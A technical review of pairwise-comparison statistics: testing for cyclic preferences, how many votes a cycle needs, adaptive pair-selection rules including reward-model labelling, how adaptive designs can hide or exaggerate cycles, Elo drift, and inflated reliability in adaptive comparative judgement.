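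The difference comes from the number of independent loops. The full design has about 390, and nearly all of them add noise from pairs with two or three outcomes. The 30 pairs with 20 outcomes form just one loop, which contains the cycle. This case was therefore ideal for the restricted version, which would have missed a cycle among the rarely compared pairs. An organiser who gives most of the queries to a few pairs can look for cycles among those pairs but learns little about the rest.

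### Basketball

Singh and Davidov applied the residual test to nine seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA), each with 30 teams. They rejected additivity in every season. The p-value was 0.045 for 2023–24 and below 0.001 for every other season.

They then looked for the teams responsible, using a looser criterion under which they removed cyclic triads until none remained. This gave a list of 12 teams for 2023–24. The lists changed a lot from year to year. A team on one season's list had a 51% chance of being on the next season's, compared with 39% for a team not on it. When they used one season's list as the suspected teams for the next, the test's power ranged from 2% to 70%.

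Rejecting additivity doesn't establish a cycle here, just as it didn't for the collections that Tang and colleagues tested. Home advantage or injuries could also explain the low p-values. Teams usually meet only two to four times in a season, and the lists count an even split as a win for either side, so many of the listed triads could have arisen by chance. The turnover in the lists is consistent with chance, although real cycles could also change as teams trade players.

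### Choices without a margin

Human judges usually pick a winner without giving a margin. For such data, Singh and Davidov suggest replacing the average margin with the observed win rate, and the score difference with the win probability predicted by the Bradley-Terry model. They report that preliminary experiments worked well, but the procedure doesn't fully account for the answers being binary, and they describe finding a better test as an open problem.

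Makur and Singh have a test designed for such choices. It estimates how far the true win probabilities are from the nearest set that the Bradley-Terry model allows. This requires an estimate of p², where p is the probability that one item beats another, and the test uses the share of pairs of votes in which that item won both. A pair of items with only one vote therefore adds nothing to the estimate. If judges compare all pairs of n items k times each, the smallest departure from the model that any test can reliably detect, measured as a typical error in win probability, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Quadrupling either the votes per pair or the number of items halves it.

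The theory assumes that the organiser fixed the pairs without looking at the answers, which rules out adaptive selection. The test can also reject judgments that do fit a set of scores, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes a particular curve relating score differences to win probabilities, and the judgments may follow another curve. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) extends the approach to a family of curves, though again only for pairs that judges compared.

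### How many votes a loop needs

A single round of votes on a triad is very weak evidence of whether the triad contains a cycle. Three equally good items produce circular answers 25% of the time, and the running example, which has a real cycle, produces them only 33% of the time.

An analyst who only counted circular rounds would need about 240 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two rates, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Such a count ignores the direction of the circle. In the running example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A in 29.4% of rounds (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6), and all three results are reversed in 3.6% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4). With equal items, each direction occurs in 12.5% of rounds.

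It is much more efficient to pool the votes on each pair and add up the three observed log-odds. This amounts to a residual test on one triad, an option that Singh and Davidov mention in their earlier paper. With m votes per pair, the standard error of the sum is approximately

√( Σ 1 / (m × p × (1 − p)) )

In the running example, the standard error is 3.70/√m, where m is the number of votes per pair, and the true sum is 2.100. For an 80% chance of detection, the true sum has to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 25 votes per pair, or 75 in all.

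| Votes per pair | Majority cycle, equal items | Majority cycle, running example | Log-odds test detects the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33% | – |
| 5 | 25% | 49% | – |
| 11 | 25% | 64% | 47% |
| 25 | 25% | 82% | 81% |
| 101 | 25% | 98% | over 99% |

The last column starts at 11 votes because the approximation is unreliable for very small numbers of votes. With the log-odds test, the false alarm rate among equal items stays near 5% instead of 25%.

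For closely matched items, the number of votes per pair needed to detect a cycle is about 10.5 divided by the square of the cyclic part. Detecting the weak cycle among three of the image generators, which has a cyclic part of 0.067, would take about 2,300 votes per pair. Tversky's participant 1 had a cyclic part of about 1.0, which takes only about 15 votes per pair to detect, and Tversky collected 20. The Arena data that Tang and colleagues used averaged 181 votes per pair, which is enough to detect a cyclic part of about 0.24 in a single triad chosen beforehand.

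Searching many triads for a cycle takes more votes per pair than testing one. Among 20 items, testing all 1,140 triads at the 5% level would produce about 57 false alarms if the judgments were additive. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% requires a stricter threshold for each triad, and detecting a cycle as strong as the one in the running example then takes about 75 votes per pair instead of 25.

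With a fixed number of votes, asking about each pair more often leaves fewer pairs and so fewer loops. An organiser with 570 votes for 20 items could ask about all 190 pairs three times each (a round robin), 57 pairs ten times each, or 38 pairs fifteen times each. If a modest inconsistency is spread evenly and without pattern over all the pairs, a residual test works best with about 2(K − 1) pairs, which is 38 here. Its signal-to-noise ratio is then about 1.7 times that of the round robin, and the design with 57 pairs is almost as good. If only a few items form cycles, however, a sparse design may leave out the pairs that would reveal them, so the organiser can use some of the votes for complete triads chosen at random.

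## How adaptive methods choose the next pair

Random pairing uses many queries on pairs whose outcome is almost certain. Adaptive methods try to avoid this by choosing each pair, or each batch of pairs, based on earlier answers. Most repeat the same steps: update a record of the items, calculate a value for every candidate pair, ask about the pair with the highest value, and check whether to stop. They differ in what they record about the items and how they calculate a pair's value.

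### Sorting and binary insertion

The simplest methods store only an ordered list. In binary insertion, judges compare a new item with the one in the middle of the list. If the new item wins, it belongs in the upper half, so judges next compare it with the middle item of that half, and so on until only one place is left. Ranking 20 items this way takes at most 69 queries, and ranking 100 takes at most 573, compared with 190 and 4,950 for a round robin. Quicksort compares all the other items with one randomly chosen item, splits them into winners and losers, and repeats this within each group. It needs about 71 queries on average for 20 items and 648 for 100.

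Both methods save queries by assuming transitivity. An item that beats the middle item goes above the whole lower half, although judges never compare it with the rest of that half. If the organiser repeats each query until the majority is clear, weak stochastic transitivity is enough to guarantee the right order. With a single answer per query, one early answer that goes against the majority can permanently place an item in the wrong half.

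Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, prove favorable guarantees for Quicksort with such noisy answers, assuming the Bradley-Terry model and further conditions on the scores. They recommend sorting the items repeatedly. In their experiments, this did as well as the best active methods of the time with a tiny fraction of the computation, and much better than random sampling.

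### The information in one answer

Methods that fit scores need a measure of how much an answer would add. Let d be the score difference s(i) − s(j), p the win probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to item i, and y the answer (1 if i wins, 0 if j wins). The log-likelihood of this one answer is

y × d − ln(1 + e^d)

Its first derivative with respect to d is y − p, and its second derivative is −p(1 − p). The Fisher information is the second derivative with the sign reversed:

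information = p(1 − p)

A larger value means the likelihood falls more steeply on either side of the best-fitting d, so the data determine d more precisely. The information doesn't depend on the answer y, so the organiser can calculate it before asking, given an estimate of p. As in the earlier test for cyclic triads, the standard error of d after m queries on one pair is about 1/√(m × p(1 − p)).

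| Win probability | Information per query | Queries for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 119 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

A near-tie therefore provides almost three times as much information per query about the size of the gap as a pair whose favorite wins 90% of the time. But an organiser who only wants the order may need far less of this information. A handful of queries will show which item is better when the favorite wins 90% of the time, a gap of 2.2 log-odds. Establishing the order with the same confidence takes more than 40 times as many queries for a 55% favorite, because the gap is only 0.2. A rule that always asks about near-ties can use up its queries on pairs whose order hardly matters.

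### Pairing items with close scores

The most direct use of this result is to store all the answers, fit scores to them, ask about the pair with the smallest score difference, and refit. Adaptive comparative judgement, a popular way of marking students' work, pairs items of similar strength for this reason. The process stops after a fixed number of judgments or when a reliability statistic, the estimated share of the spread in scores that isn't due to error, reaches a target. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that pairing items this way gets more information from each judgment but can greatly increase the bias in the estimated scores. Stopping when the statistic reaches its target is then unsafe, because the statistic is calculated from those same scores.

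Comparing only close items also leaves the top and bottom of the ranking poorly connected. Suppose 20 items are equally good, so that every answer carries the maximum information of 0.25, and the organiser has 570 queries. One design arranges the items in a chain and asks about each of the 19 neighbouring pairs 30 times, while a round robin asks about every possible pair three times. Both designs estimate the difference between neighbours in the chain with a standard error of 0.37. For the two items at the ends of the chain, the standard error is 0.37 in the round robin but 1.59 in the chain design, because the errors of all 19 links add up.

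Practical versions therefore mix in other pairs. *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design*, the specification of a program for ranking 30 to 2,000 items, works roughly as follows:

1. Shuffle the items and compare each with the next, which connects all N items with N − 1 queries.
2. After every answer, update the two items' estimated scores and the uncertainty about them, using TrueSkill, a rating method similar to Elo that also tracks uncertainty.
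3. Value each candidate pair by p(1 − p). The calculation of p allows for the uncertainty, which moves it closer to 50% for items with few comparisons.
4. Ask about the most valuable pair of the type that is due. In the first four rounds, about half the queries go to items close together in the ranking, 30% link an item to a reference set from the top, middle and bottom, and the rest connect items further apart. The share for close items later rises to about 65%.
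5. For an initial 13% to 17% of queries, depending on the number of items, start instead from an item with few comparisons.
6. Refit a Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model at intervals, and stop when the fit is numerically sound, the scores are reliable and the results are stable between refits.

The program normally shows a pair at most twice, reversing the order of the items the second time, and limits any one item to about 8% of recent comparisons.

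These choices depend heavily on the judges' answers. They also assume additivity, because the program uses only the two items' scores to predict the win probability of a pair that judges never compared. In the running example, scores fitted to AB and BC give A an 84% chance of beating C, so the pair's information appears to be 0.13. The true win probability is 40%, so the information is actually 0.24.

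### Expected information about the scores

A predicted win probability of 50% can mean that two items are equally good, or that the organiser knows little about them. In the first case another answer adds almost nothing, and in the second it may add a lot. The quantity p(1 − p) is the same in both. Rules that maximise expected information gain separate the two cases by subtracting one uncertainty from another:

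expected gain = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if the scores were known

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a win probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. It is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.47 bits when p is 90%.

| What the organiser believes about the win probability | Predicted win probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
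| It is exactly 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| It is 10% or 90%, equally likely | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| It is 50% or 90%, equally likely | 70% | 0.15 bits |

The third pair is a better choice than the first, even though it is further from a tie. When the remaining uncertainty is small, the expected gain is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) × v, where p is the predicted win probability and v is the variance of the estimated score difference. A pair at 80% with a standard error of 0.5 therefore has about four times the expected gain of a pair at 50% with a standard error of 0.2.

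To apply the rule, a program stores a probability distribution over all the scores, calculates the expected gain for every candidate pair, submits the pair with the largest expected gain for comparison and updates the distribution. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out or, if the organiser prefers, until no pair offers a worthwhile gain. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) derives a fast version for normally distributed scores, in which the gain depends only on the predicted score difference and its variance. For 100 items, choosing 4,950 pairs one after another took about 16 seconds on an ordinary computer.

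The variance v also takes indirect comparisons into account. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five items. Two are clearly the best, but their order is unknown. A third is probably better than a fourth, and the fifth loses to everything. Nobody has compared the third with the fifth, so a method that tracks each pair separately may treat the result as equally likely to go either way and ask for that comparison. The paper argues that transitivity already makes the answer fairly certain, so the method should ask about the top two instead.

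Jayasinghe and colleagues propose three rules based on the knowledge gradient. Each rule calculates how the ranking would change after each possible answer to a query, weights the two results by their probabilities, and chooses the pair with the best expected result. The best result is the largest change in the ranking under one rule, the largest fall in uncertainty about the items' ranks under another, and the clearest separation between scores under the third. The researchers prove that the estimated scores converge to the true scores if the Bradley-Terry model holds and every pair keeps a positive share of the queries in the long run. Always choosing the pair with the best expected result may violate the second condition, so they add some random exploration.

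Expected-gain rules choose pairs based on earlier answers, and they rely on additivity even more than pairing by close scores does. They use it both to predict win probabilities and to estimate how certain those predictions are. If additivity fails, indirect comparisons can make the estimated uncertainty v small for a pair whose prediction is badly wrong, and the rule then gives that pair low priority.

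The starting distribution matters too, especially when queries are few. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, taught a simulated robot arm how to carry objects by asking which of two movements was better. The robot had watched demonstrations that neglected some aspects of the task, such as the distance to a person. The researchers made its initial beliefs about those aspects vague, which steered the queries towards them. Averaged over 20 set-ups, this improved performance by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with using the same selection rule with uncorrected beliefs. A study with 12 people also found a clear improvement.

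### Strengthening the comparison graph

Some rules choose the next pair based only on which pairs judges have already compared, regardless of who won. Xu and colleagues describe one that strengthens the weakest part of the comparison graph. It uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, in which each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons involving that item and every other entry is minus the number of comparisons between two items. The matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue, called the algebraic connectivity, is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces and small if only a few links hold it together. The corresponding eigenvector assigns a number to each item, with very different numbers on either side of the graph's weakest division. The rule selects the pair whose numbers differ most, adds that comparison to the graph and recalculates, repeating until the budget runs out.

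Suppose judges have compared P with Q, Q with R, and R with S, once each. The eigenvector's entries for the four items are 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65, so the next query is P against S. This comparison closes the ring and raises the connectivity from 0.59 to 2. Comparing P with R instead would have raised it only to 1.

This rule doesn't use the answers, so the organiser can draw up the whole schedule in advance, and the selection isn't strictly adaptive. Choosing the links requires no assumption about transitivity, but the argument that they give the most precise scores assumes that scores are additive and that any cycle is random noise. That argument also treats all answers as equally informative, although under the Bradley-Terry model answers about a lopsided pair are less informative. Because the schedule doesn't depend on the answers, a few misleading early ones can't distort it. Xu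 and colleagues found that the rule was sometimes more efficient than their expected-gain rule when the expected-gain rule received bad answers at the start.

Both rules also created triads earlier than random pairing did. In simulated designs for 16 items, they shortened the period in which the graph contained loops that don't split into triads, so checking triads alone could cover all the recorded inconsistency sooner.

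### Learned reward functions

A language model can produce more answers than judges could compare, so developers train a reward model to calculate scores from features of the text instead of scoring each answer separately. Each judgment can then change the scores of many other answers. The adaptive program stores the labelled pairs, the current model, and an estimate of the model's uncertainty about each kind of feature. For each unlabelled pair, it estimates the score difference and calculates a confidence interval around it.

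Selection rules use these two numbers differently. In this invented example, the half-width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval.

| Candidate pair | Estimated score difference | Half-width | Half-width minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A widest-interval rule picks the first pair, even though its interval lies entirely above zero and so the order is already clear. A near-tie rule picks the second. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes the quantity in the last column, which is how far the interval still has to shrink before the order is clear. The paper's rule picks the third pair. If this quantity is negative for every pair, the program can stop. Another common rule, D-optimal design, picks the pair that most reduces overall uncertainty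 about the feature weights.

Zhao and Jun show how much the choice of rule can matter when an answer on one pair gives no information about the others. Suppose d − 1 pairs have a score difference of 1 and the last has a small difference ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, while a widest-interval rule needs on the order of d/ε² because it keeps returning to the easy pairs long after their order is clear. For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these figures are 200 and 10,000.

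Zhao and Jun assume that one set of weights reproduces every win probability and that no pair is an exact tie. If the features of a pair are the difference between the features of its two answers, as in their tests on real data, this implies additivity, so preferences among answers to the same prompt cannot form a cycle. Adaptive selection also undermines the confidence intervals, because the standard formula is valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the judgments. The paper's second, more elaborate algorithm addresses this by collecting new judgments on all the chosen pairs at the end and fitting the final model only to those.

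### Savings against random pairing

Most experiments measure accuracy after a given number of queries, so the saving in queries depends on how accurate the ranking has to be. Several reuse existing human judgments. For *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), about 300 participants compared every pair in their own selection of publication venues. The researchers fitted rankings to the first part of each person's answers, taking the answers once in the order their pairing algorithm had chosen and ten times in random order. Rankings from the algorithm's order approached the final ranking faster and predicted the remaining answers better.

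Xu and colleagues replayed larger collections in the same way. They used 38,400 comparisons of video quality by 209 people for 10 reference videos, and 43,266 comparisons by 328 people for 15 reference images. Over 100 runs for each video or image, both the connectivity rule and the expected-gain rule beat random pairing, and the expected-gain rule did slightly better than the connectivity rule on the videos. The expected-gain rule also beat random pairing on the reading difficulty of 491 documents. For the videos, they judged accuracy against the ranking fitted to all the comparisons. The experiment therefore measured how fast each method approached that ranking, not whether any ranking described the judgments well.

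Simulations allow more control, but they usually assume transitivity. Jayasinghe and colleagues gave 5 to 25 items true abilities and tested six ways of choosing pairs, with 5 to 30 comparisons per item and 50 runs per setting. At low to moderate noise, choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked best. It clearly beat random pairing and also did better than the knowledge-gradient rules, which the researchers had designed to improve on it. At the highest noise level, the knowledge-gradient rule based on separating the scores gave better rankings.

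A near-tie rule can also do worse than random pairing. Zhao and Jun tested one on 100 artificial pairs, 60 with large score differences and 40 with small ones. The 40 close pairs had similar features, so labeling them gave little information about the other pairs. After both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the near-tie rule had established the order of significantly fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. On real human preferences between chatbot answers, the same rule started slowly but eventually came close to Zhao and Jun's own method, which did best. These results are averages over 50 runs with a simple reward model that adjusted only the weights of fixed text features.

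The benefit of active selection may disappear when researchers train whole language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The study used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and automatic judges in place of people. Each model produced several answers to every prompt, and the researchers chose pairs for the judge either at random or with an active rule. Compared with random selection, the active rule barely changed how often judges preferred the trained model to its starting version, but each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are varied enough to make even random pairs informative.

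Oh and colleagues' active rule first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's implied scores. A near-tie rule would instead choose the pairs with the smallest difference. *CoAct* (2026) describes a similar two-stage method that selects the pairs whose order the model is least certain about, but Oh and colleagues did not test that version.

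The active rule did help in one unstable case. When the researchers trained the small model Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The gap between random and active selection was much smaller for the stronger models.

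## Whether adaptive selection hides or exaggerates cycles

Adaptive selection can hide cycles, and it can also make judgments look more cyclic than they are. Cycles in the judges' preferences are a property of the win probabilities, so choosing different pairs doesn't change them unless the questions themselves change the judges' minds. But the choice of pairs determines which answers the organiser collects, so it can remove or multiply cycles in the data. Whether cycles affect the ranking is a separate question, because a cycle can decide the order of the items without appearing in the data, and circular answers can be common in data where no cycle affects the ranking.

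Calculations from known win probabilities prove that adaptive selection can both hide and exaggerate cycles. There is little evidence on how often it does so with human judges. Most of it comes from simulations without cycles and from studies of schoolwork that measured how reliable the scores were.

### Pairs that a sorting method skips

Sorting methods can hide a cycle completely. Suppose an organiser runs Quicksort on the running example (A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70%, C beats A 60%), and every answer follows the majority. If Quicksort starts with B, comparing A and C with it, the result is A, B, C, which places A above C without comparing them. Starting with A gives C, A, B, and starting with C gives B, C, A. Each time, Quicksort skips the pair that would have completed the cycle.

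With three items, Quicksort compares the third pair only if the starting item won both its comparisons or lost both, and then neither result could produce a cycle. With any number of items, the final order from one run of Quicksort or binary insertion agrees with every answer (or every majority, if each pair gets several votes), so the answers from a single run never contain a cycle, however cyclic the preferences are. Repeated sorting with different starting items, which Maystre and Grossglauser recommend for accuracy, collects the missing answers. In the running example, three runs, each with a different starting item, cover each pair twice, but the analyst still has to pool the runs to find the cycle.

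Adaptive comparative judgement, used to mark students' work, relies on a similar inference. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, explains the method's efficiency with a chain in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats D. Kimbell calls it extremely probable that A would beat D, so the algorithm compares closer pairs instead. If the win probability is 70% at each step and the judgments are additive, A would beat D 93% of the time. In the running example, this inference fails after two steps, because A usually loses to C.

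### Three rankings that confirm themselves

A rule based on fitted scores can leave a pair out indefinitely, even though it doesn't exclude any pair in advance. Suppose the organiser of the running example starts with many queries on two of the three pairs, fits scores, and then asks only about pairs whose items' scores differ by less than 1 log-odds unit. This limit excludes pairs in which the fitted scores imply that the favourite wins more than 73% of the time.

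| Pairs in the start | Fitted ranking | Missing pair | Score gap on the missing pair | Predicted wins of the higher-ranked item | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB and BC | A, B, C | AC | 1.69 | 84% | 40% |
| BC and CA | B, C, A | AB | 1.25 | 78% | 30% |
| CA and AB | C, A, B | BC | 1.25 | 78% | 30% |

In all three cases the gap on the missing pair is above 1, so the organiser never asks about it. The gaps on the other two pairs are 0.85 or less, so the organiser keeps asking about them, and the results keep matching the fitted scores exactly. Three organisers with the same judges and the same rule could therefore reach three contradictory rankings, and each organiser's new answers would appear to confirm their own ranking. More data would only make them more confident. After 1,000 answers on each of AB and BC, the estimated lead of A over C is 1.69 with a standard error of 0.10,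 although most judges prefer C to A.

The cycle can't be seen in the data, but it has a very large effect on the ranking. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan used these spanning-tree designs in their proof, except that here the judges' answers keep the organiser using one.

Any limit between 0.85 and 1.25 has the same effect for all three starts. A rule that always selects the pair with the closest scores also locks in, even without a limit. This difference matters for weak cycles. In the cycle among three image generators, the gap on a missing pair would be at most 0.16, so a rule with a limit of 1 would select all three pairs, while a rule that always selects the closest pair could still skip one.

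Chance can also break the lock. After 100 answers on each of two pairs, the estimated gap on the missing pair falls below 1 about 1% of the time for the first start in the table, and about 20% of the time for the other two. Once the organiser asks about the missing pair, the answers contradict the prediction and shrink the gap further. All three pairs then stay within the limit, the scores approach those of the balanced design, and the cycle becomes visible.

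Lock-in does not occur if each pair's share of the queries is proportional to its predicted information, p(1 − p), because no pair's share then falls to zero. Under this rule, the only scores consistent with the shares they produce are 0.137, 0 and −0.137, almost the same as with equal shares. Lock-in thus requires a rule that can exclude a pair completely or almost completely.

These calculations use invented win probabilities, so they prove that lock-in is possible but not that it has happened with real judges. Practical programs usually include some pairs that are further apart, and in larger pools a contradiction can affect the scores in other ways.

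### Circular answers without a cycle

Adaptive selection can exaggerate cycles when it favors close pairs, because chance has the most influence on those answers. The table shows how often one vote on each of three pairs gives a circular result when the items are evenly spaced and the judgments are additive, so that no true cycle exists.

| Win probability between neighbours | Circular results |
|---|---|
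| 50% (equal items) | 25% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 2% |

The rate of circular answers could therefore rise from 2% to 25% when an organiser switches from widely spaced triads to near-equal ones, even though the preferences contain no cycle. This may explain part of the difference that Xu, Ruis and colleagues found between similar and well-separated language models.

Selective pairing can raise the rate of circular triads while lowering their number. Take 20 evenly spaced items, each of which beats the next 70% of the time, again with additive judgments. With one vote on each of the 190 pairs, about 10 of the 1,140 triads are circular on average, or 0.9%. If the organiser asks only about items one or two places apart, the 37 pairs form 18 triads, of which about 2.7 are circular, or 15%. Comparing the percentages would suggest that selective pairing had revealed much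 more inconsistency, but comparing the counts would suggest that it had removed most of it. To tell whether either figure is unusual, the analyst has to calculate how many of the same triads would be circular under the fitted scores.

Assigning raters unevenly across pairs can create a cycle that isn't due to chance. Suppose two raters rank the items A, B, C and a third ranks them C, B, A. If all three judge every pair, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so there is no cycle. But if only the third rater judges A against C, the data show C over A, which creates a false cycle. If each rater represents a large group, collecting more votes with the same assignment only makes this cycle look more certain.

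An adaptive schedule can produce this pattern unintentionally. A rule may leave the comparison of A and C until late because their order seems clear, and the raters working by then may differ from those who judged the earlier pairs. Sending difficult pairs to a specialist panel carries the same risk.

Uneven assignment can also hide a real cycle. In Condorcet's example, three raters rank the items A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If only the first rater compares A with C, A wins, and the data show the consistent order A, B, C instead of the majority cycle.

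### Why a correct model tolerates adaptive choice

Since the answers influence which pairs come next, one might expect an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to be invalid for adaptive data. If the model is correct, however, the likelihood stays valid. For each query, let r be the probability that the rule picks this pair, given the earlier answers, and let m be the probability that the model gives to the answer that the judge chose. The probability of the whole record is a product over all the queries:

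probability of the record = (r₁ × m₁) × (r₂ × m₂) × (r₃ × m₃) × …

Only the m terms depend on the scores. The r terms depend on the rule and on the answers already recorded, so they are the same for every set of scores. The product is therefore maximised by the same scores as if the organiser had fixed those pairs in advance. A Bayesian analysis can ignore the r terms for the same reason. The argument assumes that the rule uses no information about the items beyond the recorded answers, and that each answer depends only on the two items in the query.

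Estimates can still be biased when the likelihood is valid. Suppose judges are evenly split between items A and B, and the organiser stops after one vote if A wins it but otherwise asks for a second. A's recorded win rate is then 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, which averages 62.5%, although the true win probability is 50%.

*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes a general problem with adaptive schedules. An item usually meets strong opponents only if it has done well, so the list of pairs contains information about the scores, which the usual error formulas ignore. If the schedule is fixed, the analyst can treat the list as given when working out the likely error, because it contains no such information.

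One study simulated 100 items with 20 comparisons each, using judgments that fitted the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. It compared random with Swiss pairing and tested four standard penalties on large scores that are meant to reduce bias. With random pairing, all four reduced bias substantially. With Swiss pairing, only one did, and it was not the penalty most common in educational research. The successful penalty has the effect of adding a small number of wins and losses between every pair of items, including pairs that were never compared. Simulating new data from the fitted model, measuring the bias there and correcting for it also removed most of the error.

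If the model is wrong, the protection fails more fundamentally. The r terms still drop out of the maximisation, but the fitted scores now depend on each pair's share of the queries. Under an adaptive rule, early answers affect those shares, so they can permanently affect the scores. In the lock-in example, all three rankings come from correctly maximising the likelihood, and they differ because the starting pairs were different.

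A model that gives each pair its own win probability would keep the protection, because it doesn't assume additivity. But it would have no estimate for a pair the organiser never asked about.

### Ratings that do not settle

The likelihood argument applies to scores fitted to all the answers at once. Elo ratings with a fixed K keep changing, and under adaptive pairing they can fail to settle around any value, even if the judgments are perfectly additive.

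In *Keeping Elo alive*, Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025) showed this for learning software, which treats a student's attempt at an exercise as a match. A correct answer raises the student's rating and lowers the exercise's. They simulated 1,000 students who each made 1,000 attempts at exercises from a pool of 200, and repeated the simulation 500 times. The chance of a correct answer followed a model equivalent to Bradley-Terry, and the true abilities and difficulties never changed.

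The software selected exercises either at random or to match the current ratings, and it either updated the exercises' ratings or kept them fixed at their true values. In three of the four combinations, the students' average ratings stabilised close to the true values. When the software matched exercises to students and updated the ratings of both, the ratings kept spreading apart.

The cause is a feedback loop between rating errors and selection. An exercise rated too high looks harder than it is, so it is more likely to go to a strong student. That student answers it correctly more often than the ratings predict and gains points. Hard exercises tend to go to students who are rated too high, so those students fail more often than predicted and the exercises gain points too. The reverse happens at the lower end.

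Two further simulations support this explanation. The spread stopped growing when Bolsinova and colleagues matched exercises to students by true difficulty and true ability, so that rating errors could not affect the matching. It also stopped when they kept two separate ratings for every student and exercise, using one to choose the exercise and the other to record the result. The paired ratings took about five times as many answers to settle as ratings under random selection.

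Earlier simulations support the same conclusion. Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking with (Un)Certainty*, simulated 200 players and 50 exercises. The spread of the ratings exceeded its true value after about a fifth of the games and kept growing. Bolsinova and colleagues also cite a 2015 proof that, in ordinary competitions with very many players, Elo ratings converge to the true values if everyone plays everyone. The same work found convergence problematic if players meet only opponents of similar strength.

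The effect seems to be small in practice. Bolsinova and colleagues report that in real data from Hofman's team, the spread of abilities grew by about 3% over four years. Their own simulation used a constant K of 0.3 log-odds, or about 52 chess rating points. Many real systems reduce K over time, especially for exercises, which brings them closer to the stable case with fixed difficulties. The growing spread also matters less to someone who needs only a ranking.

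Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan suggest that ratings may not converge under adaptive pairing because they depend on which pairs are compared. Their theorem can't be the whole explanation, because it concerns judgments that aren't additive, and the simulated answers were additive. The ratings failed to settle because pairs were chosen using ratings that contained errors, so an analyst who sees ratings drift under adaptive pairing can't treat the drift as evidence of cycles.

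With a cycle, a fixed K would also make Elo less likely than a batch fit to stay locked. In the lock-in example, a K of 20 rating points makes each score gap fluctuate by about 0.34 log-odds around its long-run value. A gap of 1.25 would therefore often fall below 1, and the organiser would soon ask about the missing pair. In a batch fit, these fluctuations die out as answers accumulate.

### The dispute over adaptive comparative judgement

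The best evidence from human judges comes from educational assessment, where researchers have argued for a decade about whether adaptive pairing makes scores look more reliable than they are. Kimbell, who took part in the original project at Goldsmiths, University of London, reports that its main trial in 2009 covered 357 design portfolios from 17 schools. Twenty-eight judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The first four rounds used Swiss pairing. Later rounds used a target gap of 0.67 log-odds between paired portfolios, at which the favorite wins about 66% of the time.

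The trial reported a reliability of 0.95. This figure is the scale separation reliability, the statistic that adaptive comparative judgement can use as a stopping rule:

reliability = (variance of the fitted scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the fitted scores

In the trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, so error appeared to account for only 5% of the variance.

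The formula gives too high a value if adaptive pairing spreads the scores too far apart and the standard errors don't reflect it. Suppose all the items are equally good. Some win their first comparisons by luck, and the algorithm then pairs them with other lucky winners. Each can now keep its high score by winning half of its comparisons, because its opponents have high scores too. Comparisons with low-scoring items would expose the error, but the algorithm seldom selects them.

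Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, found by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random judgments. The true reliability in that case is zero, because there is no real order to recover.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then found the same inflation with real judges and English essays. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but when judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, the estimate was only 0.82 (0.84 in the later journal version). Error therefore accounted for about a sixth of the variance in the scores, not the 3% implied by the adaptive estimate. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.70 (later 0.72), yet its scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's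 marks for the same essays and for other essays, so adaptive pairing had not clearly improved the scores.

Kimbell describes a trial that the software's developers ran with the International Baccalaureate, in which two panels independently judged the same essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two panels' results correlated at only 0.64. In two mathematics studies with the same algorithm, the corresponding correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, with reported reliabilities around 0.9. The panels in the essay trial may have valued different qualities, so adaptive pairing may not be the only reason for the gap. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) lists disagreement among raters, adaptive pairing and a small true spread as conditions under which the reliability formula can give too high a value.

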